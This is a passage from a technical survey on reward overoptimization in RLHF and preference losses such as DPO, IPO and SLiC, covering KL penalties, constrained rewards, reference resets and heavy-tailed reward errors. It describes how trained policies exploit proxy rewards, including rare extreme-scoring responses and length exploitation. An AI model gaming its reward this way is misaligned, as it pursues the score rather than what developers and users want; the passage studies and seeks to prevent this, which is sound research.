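A fixed β doesn't reliably produce a fixed distance in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it. If $K$ is the current KL and $K^*$ the target, each update is

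$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \frac{K}{K^*} - 1$$

Here $e$ is the relative error, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose the target is 8 nats, the current KL is 12, and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If KL stays well above the target, β doubles after about 35 such updates. If KL falls below the target, β shrinks and the policy can again move farther from the starting model.

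If nobody stops this run, its KL stays around 8 nats, and the controller adjusts β to keep it there. The developer no longer has to worry about the scale of the rewards, but does have to choose a target KL. The controller also pushes the policy all the way to that target, because β keeps falling while KL is below it. If quality peaks at 5 nats, the run goes past the peak and stays near 8.

A policy held at a constant KL from the starting model can still change which responses it favors and gain more proxy reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalized policies got more proxy reward at a given KL than unpenalized ones, with no measurable improvement in gold score.

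Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that practitioners have since gone back to a small constant β, or use no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models. One widely used open-source library deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

### Constraints on the reward

A hard cap on KL leads to much the same place as the controller, since the usual way to enforce a cap is to raise β when the policy exceeds it and lower β when it doesn't. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the limit on the proxy reward instead. They call the score beyond which more proxy reward means less true reward the proxy point. Their most successful method looks for the policy closest to the reference model whose scores are exactly at the proxy points:

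$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each reward } i$$

Each reward $r_i$ has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that training adjusts along with the policy. The weight rises while the reward is below its target $\theta_i$ and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. If the run continues, it should settle with every reward at its target and as little drift from the starting model as possible.

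They tested this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity stood in for the true reward. The researchers tuned ordinary PPO and the constrained method for runs of 128,000 steps, then trained both three times as long. The constrained method was more stable, which is direct evidence that it tolerates over-training, but the experiment used three seeds, a small model and no human judgments.

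The targets have to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, quality rose faster but leveled off lower. Quality also suffered when the targets were 10% too high, because the policy optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful. A 10% error is large here, since the intent score only ranged from about 0.44 to 0.50 in the runs that located its proxy point. The two rewards also affected each other, so the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points found by maximizing each reward separately.

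Finding these targets requires measuring the true reward. The first version of the method needed several complete runs. A later version searched during a single run of 256,000 steps, evaluating the policy at each set of targets before trying another. It performed well, but the range of reasonable targets was small, so the search may have started close to good ones. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It found the proxy point by running PPO without a penalty and plotting the results against a gold model, but someone training on human labels doesn't have a gold model.

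With a single reward, the constraint leads in theory to the same family of policies as the penalty. The policy closest to the reference model with a given average proxy reward is again the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, for some β. The user therefore still has to guess a number, whether it is a coefficient, a KL target or a reward target. The constrained method has a clearer advantage with several rewards, because they may stop being useful at different points and each can have its own limit.

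### Schedules for the coefficient

A developer can also schedule changes in β in advance. Where an unattended run settles depends on the final value of β, since the objective at the end of training contains only that value. If β falls to zero, the run ends like one with no penalty. If β rises and levels off, the policy moves away from the reference model quickly at first and then comes partway back. If β keeps rising without limit, the policy returns to the reference model and loses everything it gained from training.

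A falling schedule with pauses for evaluation amounts to the cautious search described above. A rising one relies on the policy regaining quality as it moves back toward the starting model, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) mentions β schedules as a possible remedy for overoptimization but leaves them to future work.

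### A reference model that moves

All the methods so far measure distance from a fixed model. If the reference model is updated during training, the policy may never settle. Suppose training reaches the balance point for some $\beta$, and the developer then makes the resulting policy the new reference and continues with the same proxy reward. The next balance point multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds the factor is $e^{kr/\beta}$, which gives the same policy as a single run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. When rewards are normally distributed, five rounds of 2 nats each take the policy 50 nats from the starting model, although it is never more than 2 nats from its current reference. With enough rounds, the policy ends up where an unpenalized run would take it, so the developer still has to decide when to stop, now by choosing the number of resets.

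Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference model during training, mainly in DPO and related losses. In a soft update, they mixed part of the current policy's weights into the reference model at every step. In a hard update, they replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. They argue that distance from the original model does no harm if quality improves. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies with different values of β and had GPT-4 rate the responses. Fixed and updated references gave similar ratings at low KL. At high KL, ratings fell with the fixed reference and stayed higher with the updated one, which also reached a higher peak rating overall.

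Soft updates raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO from 15.9% to 21.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than they won on both dialogue and summarization, while hard updates won more often than they lost. The experiments compared settings of β and update rates but did not test what happens when training continues far beyond its best point.

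A later experiment did find a decline over repeated resets. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three rounds of DPO, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. Between rounds, the policy wrote new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labeled them. The researchers reversed 10% of the labels to imitate human error. Quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third, despite the new responses. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass into the next reference model and accumulate.

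Resets have been more successful in long runs on problems with checkable answers. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They found that a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model could dominate the objective and stall learning, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent policy and restarted the optimizer. Validation scores had begun to fall by the end of the first stage, but rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. The final model beat the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

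*ProRL* also combines KL control with reference resets, and NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports continued gains after more than 3,000 steps. But the NVIDIA researchers could tell when to reset the reference because their validation problems had known answers. They did so when validation scores fell or stopped improving. With learned preferences, there are no known answers to reveal a fall in quality, and resetting just because the proxy reward has stalled may move the policy further past its peak quality.

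In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy and derive conditions under which training stays stable. If the policy moves steadily, such an average trails it by a roughly constant amount, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can get from the starting model.

Other resets move the policy back toward the initial model. For example, a developer can keep a moving average of the policy's weights and periodically set the policy to that average, then restart the average from the initial model. The policy's distance from the initial model then rises and falls in cycles. How far these cycles drift from the initial model depends on how often the developer resets and how much of the initial model remains in the average.

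### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting KL relies on the assumption that a policy close to the reference model can't get a huge proxy reward without real improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Stock-market returns are a familiar example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

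If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can behave exactly like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally give a response with an enormous score. Suppose it gives responses scoring above $x$ with probability $10/x$. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10 points. The table shows the KL this requires when the reference model's responses score above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, a heavy tail, and with probability $e^{-x}$, a light one.

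| Score exceeded, $x$ | Share of responses changed | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL needed for the exploit approaches zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. In the last row, only one response in 10,000 has changed, so average quality is almost the same as before training. In this case, neither a small KL nor a large β guarantees that training has improved quality.

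The theorem needs the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed under the reference model and to have a finite average. True quality must be light-tailed for it to stay near its starting level. The error doesn't have to be independent of quality. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty both KL and reward are more likely to grow without limit, which could still allow real gains. They are more worried about a cap or target on KL, where a policy can trade quality for more severe exploits. They support this concern with a toy model, not a proof.

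They also proved that overoptimization does not occur if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. Under those conditions, lowering β toward zero makes true quality grow without bound.

To see which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, but its scores on the chat model's responses, which are closer to what a real policy writes, looked light-tailed.

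Since sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for high-scoring text directly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the chat model and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. This is far from the catastrophic case, but the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

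The independence assumption is weaker. Gao and colleagues observed a clear decline in gold score, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on response quality. In one of their examples, the proxy makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

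A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because no single response can score high enough to raise the average by itself. It doesn't prevent the slower decline from dependent errors. Bounding can also distort the goal when extreme values are real. For example, a trading system trained on a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### When a program checks the answer

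Many recent developers have dropped the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. According to Lambert, the recipe for GLM-5, a 2026 model, removes it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

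A reward model learned from preferences is reliable mainly on responses like those it was trained on, so distance from the reference model is a rough measure of how far its scores can be trusted. Distance matters much less when a program compares the final answer with a known solution, because the program is as accurate on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is also bounded, which rules out the heavy-tail problem.

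With a binary reward and a very small positive β, the best policy is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, this policy is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the reference model, however small β becomes. If β is zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same answer in the same words each time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that this leaves the model free to forget abilities that the reward doesn't test.

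*Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, kept the penalty, with β at 0.0001, because it stabilized training and kept responses varied. The researchers think the arguments for removing it apply mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already reason coherently. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL term made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, with errors increasing during training. That term penalized distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses, because the models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference. The result is evidence for limiting how fast a policy changes. Lambert sees current work on regularization heading in the same direction. He reports that in long tasks with many tool calls, the main failures come from a mismatch between the policy in training and the copy that generates responses,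 not from distance to the starting model.

A checking program also tests only part of what people want. In the third stage of NVIDIA's run, responses suddenly became longer, mostly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the researchers added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

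## Direct preference losses: which peak early and which hold up

DPO and its relatives give developers no separate penalty to adjust. The coefficient β is part of the loss, and the policy generates no responses during training, so the loss doesn't measure how far the policy's current responses have drifted from the reference model. If nobody stops the run, the outcome depends largely on the shape of the loss.

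### One margin, three curves

DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) all act on the same quantity. This is the margin, the amount by which training has widened the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin is zero when training starts. At a margin of 10, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write all three losses as convex functions of $u = \beta\Delta$:

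$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(u) \qquad \text{IPO: } (u-1)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-u)$$

The slope of each function determines how strongly a training step pushes the two responses apart. The table gives the slope with its sign reversed, so training widens the margin where the number is positive and narrows it where the number is negative.

| $u$ | Margin if β = 0.1 | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
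| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | −8.0 | 0 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening margins that are already large. Under plain gradient descent, if the margin's sensitivity to the weights stays constant, the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each doubling of the number of steps then adds about 0.7/β, which is 7 at a β of 0.1 and 69 at a β of 0.01. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β, and training shrinks the margin if it goes above that. SLiC's gradient for a pair is zero at and beyond the same margin, so updates from other pairs can still increase it.

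Some papers write IPO as $(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$ instead. This halves the target margin and changes the size of the gradient, so the same β can have different effects in different code.

DPO's endless push comes partly from the way developers collect labels. Suppose a share $q$ of labelers would prefer the first of two responses. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss as an average over the two possible labels, weighted by $q$. This average is lowest when

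$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a β of 0.1 and 90% agreement ($q = 0.9$), DPO's best margin is 22. But most datasets have only one label per pair, which amounts to setting $q$ to 1, and the best margin is then infinite. IPO's best margin is $(2q-1)/\beta$, which never exceeds 1/β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when the data contain no disagreement.

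Kim and colleagues also measured how wrong labels affect DPO. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, for one epoch (one pass over the data) and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. When they reversed each preference with a probability of 30%, the model's win rate fell from 43.8% to 36.2%. Their variant of DPO penalizes the model for being confident about pairs on which labelers disagree. Under the same judge, the variant did worse than DPO when both used clean labels or labels with 30% noise, and better only when the noise reached 60%. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, the variant is identical to DPO unless the developer softens the labels by hand. They evaluated the models only after training ended, so the results don't show whether noisy labels also make performance peak earlier.

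### KTO and SimPO

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on individual responses labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Its loss depends on each response's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes the loss as comparing this log-ratio with a reference point based on the policy's KL divergence, with separate weights for good and bad examples. A sigmoid shrinks the gradient once a good response is far above the reference point or a bad one is far below it, but as with DPO, the gradient never quite reaches zero.

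SimPO drops the reference model. Its margin $m$ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under the policy alone, and its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$$

SimPO's γ is a target margin, but unlike IPO's target, it doesn't stop training. When $\beta m$ reaches γ, the push to increase the margin is still at half its maximum strength, and it fades gradually as the margin grows. SimPO also has no reference probabilities to anchor the policy.

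*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that training SimPO to convergence is unsafe. It also notes that KTO's training procedure doesn't exactly minimize its stated loss, which could in principle prevent it from converging. Both points come from the form of the losses and don't show how quickly quality falls after the peak.

Comparisons of final scores don't show this either. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tested several losses on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. The models averaged 8.13 before preference training, 9.05 after DPO, 8.98 after SimPO, 8.88 after IPO and 8.78 after KTO. KTO's average was lower mostly because of Mistral-7B, which scored 7.9 with KTO and 8.9 with DPO. These scores suggest that a developer who stops at a sensible point loses little by choosing one loss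 over another. Until someone publishes over-training curves for KTO and SimPO, the safest assumption is that they tolerate extra steps no better than DPO does.

### Win rates within a single epoch

The most direct comparison of DPO, IPO and SLiC dates from 2024 and used models that were weak even then. Rafailov and colleagues trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each model on summaries, then ran preference training separately with each loss at seven values of β, for one epoch of about 92,000 pairs. At several points in each run, the model summarized 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

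With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with small β, which constrains the policy only loosely, did best after 25% of the epoch and then declined while KL kept growing. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 steps, so these runs peaked only about 30 steps after the 150-step learning rate warmup ended. This timing is a rough estimate because each run had few checkpoints and a win rate over 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

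DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO was less prone to decline and ended at a lower KL for the same β. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO runs showed little or no decline. The smallest models moved much further from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately with all three losses. They also learned to exploit summary length more than the larger models did.

SLiC did no better than DPO, even though its push stops at a margin of 1/β. This may be because that margin is 100 at a β of 0.01, which a short run might never reach. SLiC pushes at full strength until then, whereas IPO's push has already fallen to half at a margin of 50.

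IPO's advantage may come partly from moving the policy less at a given β, so a larger β could give DPO some of the same effect. The advantage still matters to someone who sets β once and leaves the run alone.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in distance $d$, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the formula. The two curves imply very different costs for a late stop. At twice the peak distance the formula leaves 61% of the gain, but a quadratic that starts at the reference model's win rate leaves none:

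$$\frac{R(k\,d^*)}{R(d^*)} = k\,(2-k)$$

At 1.5 times the peak distance, the figures are 89% and 75%. The earlier table of retained gain is therefore one plausible reading of the data for direct losses, but a reading with considerably less retained gain fits nearly as well.

### Newer models

DPO also declines on a newer model. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, released in 2024, on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC but did not repeat the IPO runs.

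Barla and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons between answers from many models, including GPT-4. They measured each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. All three models' win rates rose during the first few epochs and then fell substantially.

The decline recurs across models, but its timing varies widely. The loosely constrained Pythia runs peaked within a quarter of an epoch, and these newer models peaked after a few epochs. Newer models aren't necessarily more tolerant, because the studies also differ in dataset, settings and opponent. A common rule such as "train for one epoch" would have stopped training far too late in the Pythia study and possibly too early in the other.

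Experiments on recent models provide less evidence that IPO resists decline. Its average MT-Bench score was 0.17 points below DPO's, so it offers no obvious benefit to someone who can find the peak. IPO is appealing when the peak can't be found, and the main evidence for using it then is still the Pythia experiments.

### Probability that moves to unseen responses

A DPO policy can move most of its probability to responses that no labeler has judged. Contradictory labels made this possible in the earlier example with three responses, but it can also happen without them, because a comparison constrains only how likely one response is relative to the other, not how likely the two are in total.

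| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Unseen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy A | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 |

In both policies the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. DPO, IPO and SLiC each give the two policies the same loss, even though policy A is what the developer wanted and policy B will almost always give an answer that nobody has checked.

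Real datasets leave far more room for this, because each pair fixes at most one difference between log-probabilities, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Many low-loss policies fit the same labels, so the network and the optimizer determine which one a run reaches. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would at least score the unseen response once the policy began to generate it. That score might be wrong, but it could also be low enough for training to make the response less likely.

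To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation in which a small neural network makes a series of three-way choices. They trained it on three example sequences, then on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, and at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a large share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the training data. The amount varied between repeated DPO runs. Training on one preference is an extreme case of scarce data, chosen to make the effect visible, but it shows that neither IPO's fixed margin nor a larger β always prevents this shift.

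They also suggest why small values of β might make it worse. The value that DPO implicitly assigns to a partial response depends on the values of every possible next token, and most of those tokens appear in no labeled response. As β gets smaller, the calculation comes closer to taking the highest of these values, so a single overestimated value can have a large influence.

Missing coverage may not be the full explanation. In earlier experiments, Tang and colleagues found that models trained on stored pairs declined more than models trained on fresh responses, and that differences in data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the gap, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

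### A brake that weakens with distance

Nguyen and colleagues propose another cause, which is that the restraint built into these losses works only near the reference model. Write $g$ for any of the three convex functions. For small margins, the loss is approximately

$$g(0) + g'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The middle term pushes the two responses in each pair apart. The last term, which is squared, penalizes large margins. If the responses came from the current policy, this penalty would push the weights in the same direction as a KL penalty. In ordinary DPO the responses come from a fixed dataset, so the match breaks down as the policy moves away from that data. As it moves farther, the squared term tends to lower the probability of both stored responses, which leaves more probability for other responses.

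They checked this on a problem with four possible actions by comparing the gradient of the squared term with the gradient of a real KL penalty. When β was large and the policy stayed close to its starting point, the two gradients pointed in similar directions. As β became small, the agreement dropped quickly, and the gradients sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

The approximation also shows how the losses differ. IPO's function is exactly quadratic, so its squared term keeps its full strength at any margin. DPO's curvature falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.007 at $u = 5$, and SLiC's hinge is straight on either side of its corner, so it has no squared term. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a similar argument by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who attribute the decline to curvature that vanishes as margins grow and update the reference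 model to counteract it. The difference in curvature fits the Pythia results, in which IPO held up best. But IPO's squared term is also computed only on stored responses, which would explain why IPO isn't immune to the decline.

### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses along with that of the rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between their log-probabilities. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's falls by 15, the margin rises by 10.

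Some decrease is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before preference training starts, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. For such samples, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

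This is zero if the policy equals the reference model and negative otherwise. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average, even a change that makes its answers better. (This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the one in the RLHF objective averages over the policy's.)

Rafailov and colleagues measured this decrease in likelihood on held-out preferred responses and plotted it against the win rate. The win rate rose as the likelihoods fell, then dropped once they had fallen past a certain point. A moderate decrease therefore accompanies improvement, and a policy that kept every preferred response as likely as before might not have learned much. A large decrease is a sign of drift, but nobody knows in advance where that point lies.

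The measurement takes little compute because it doesn't require generating new responses. It is harder to interpret with datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the preferred responses. Those responses may never have resembled the reference model's own, and their average log-ratio can rise or fall for other reasons.

### The two roles of β

Developers usually treat β as a restraint, expecting a smaller value to let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can be wrong, because β also scales the gradient. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

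$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training this equals $-\beta/2$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so halving β halves the first step. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

The two effects of β work against each other. A smaller β means that a pair must be further apart before the push fades, but it also makes the push weaker throughout. To see which effect wins, Kruzhilov assumes that progress on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. This number stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Since $\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$, setting the size of the gradient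 equal to τ gives $1 + e^{\beta\Delta} = \beta/\tau$, and therefore

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

If β is 2τ or less, even the first gradient is no larger than the tolerance and the policy hardly moves. If β is very large, the factor 1/β dominates and the final margin is small again. The largest margin lies in between. With $v = \beta/\tau - 1$, the derivative of $\Delta^*$ with respect to β is zero when

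$$\log v = 1 + \frac{1}{v}$$

The only solution is $v \approx 3.59$, which puts the peak at $\beta = (1+v)\,\tau \approx 4.6\,\tau$.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The runs used SGD with a fixed learning-rate setting. The table compares the average margin on validation pairs with the margin calculated from the formula, using a τ of 0.0006 estimated from the same runs. The last column gives the KL from the reference model per response token.

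| β | Margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | hardly moves | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | hardly moves | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |

Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 would increase the drift from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token, as expected, but lowering it further to 0.0005 would nearly eliminate the drift. Both 0.54 and 0.83 are large. If the rate held over a 200-token response, 0.83 nats per token would add up to 166 nats.

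Above 0.001, the measured margins are roughly a third of those from the formula, which gives the maximum for a single pair, not an average over many pairs. The formula matches the shape of the curve about right, but τ came from the same runs, so this is only a consistency check. The drift doesn't depend on the model of tolerance, and it clearly rises and then falls as β increases.

### Changing β to make a run safer

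The optimizer determines how much this matters in practice. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels a constant factor such as β. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO. In that range, raising β should restrain the policy as developers expect. The Pythia runs used RMSProp, which rescales gradients in a similar way. This probably helps explain why β and the final KL were clearly related in those runs.

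The cancellation fails when β is so small that the gradients are comparable to the tiny constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies trained with a β of one millionth or less stayed close to the reference model, while a β of 0.001 produced clear learning. A developer who picks an extremely small β to remove the restraint may therefore prevent most of the learning.

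With SGD, raising β can increase or reduce drift, depending on whether β is below or above the value that produces the most drift. A short test at two values of β, measuring KL on the policy's own responses, shows which case applies. If KL is higher at the larger β, a small increase will make the policy drift further, and only a much larger one will restrain it.

Kruzhilov also offers a version of the loss that separates the two roles. It divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but removes β from the front of the gradient. The final margin then becomes

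$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

so a larger β always means a smaller margin. With SGD, the same change amounts to dividing the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this produces better models, and eight matched pairs of runs showed no significant difference in benchmark scores.

Making up for a smaller β with a higher learning rate can produce a worse policy, even when the loss is nearly the same. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback once with a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and once with β doubled and the learning rate halved. The loss curves almost coincided, but after six epochs the first policy was about three times as far from the reference model in KL. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the second. A developer therefore can't choose β by comparing losses. The scores cover only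 the end of training, so it's unclear whether the first run had passed a higher peak.

When IPO is implemented with the loss $(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, the initial gradient has size 1/β. Lowering β raises the target margin and, under SGD, also makes the first steps larger. A small β is therefore riskier with this version of IPO than with DPO, and the favorable Pythia results don't justify keeping β small.

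With a small enough β, DPO barely changes the policy, but the run still isn't safe to leave unattended. The policy keeps its original quality only because it has learned little, and it may start to change later. When Kruzhilov trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SGD and a fairly high learning rate on a noisier dataset, the gradients in the small-β runs were weak at first but surged late in training.

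## Losses that discount poorly covered responses

DPO, IPO and SLiC can all move probability to responses that no labeler has judged. Several newer methods try to prevent this through pessimism, which means scoring a response lower when there is little data about it. This favors a response that has tested as fairly good over one that might be excellent but has hardly been tested. Some of these methods come with proofs that the trained policy can't end up much worse than the reference model, which would be valuable to someone who can't tell when performance peaks during training.

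### Coverage and two kinds of guarantee

Pessimism needs a measure of coverage. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the responses that labelers compared. Their coverage coefficient is then the average, over the policy's own responses, of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and under the reference model:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

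The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself, and higher values mean worse coverage. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response half the time, the coefficient is 2. If the reference model gives it once in 1,000 times, the coefficient is 1,000.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so rare but extreme changes have little effect on it. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a million. Its KL is only 0.08 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 101. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the coverage coefficient is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

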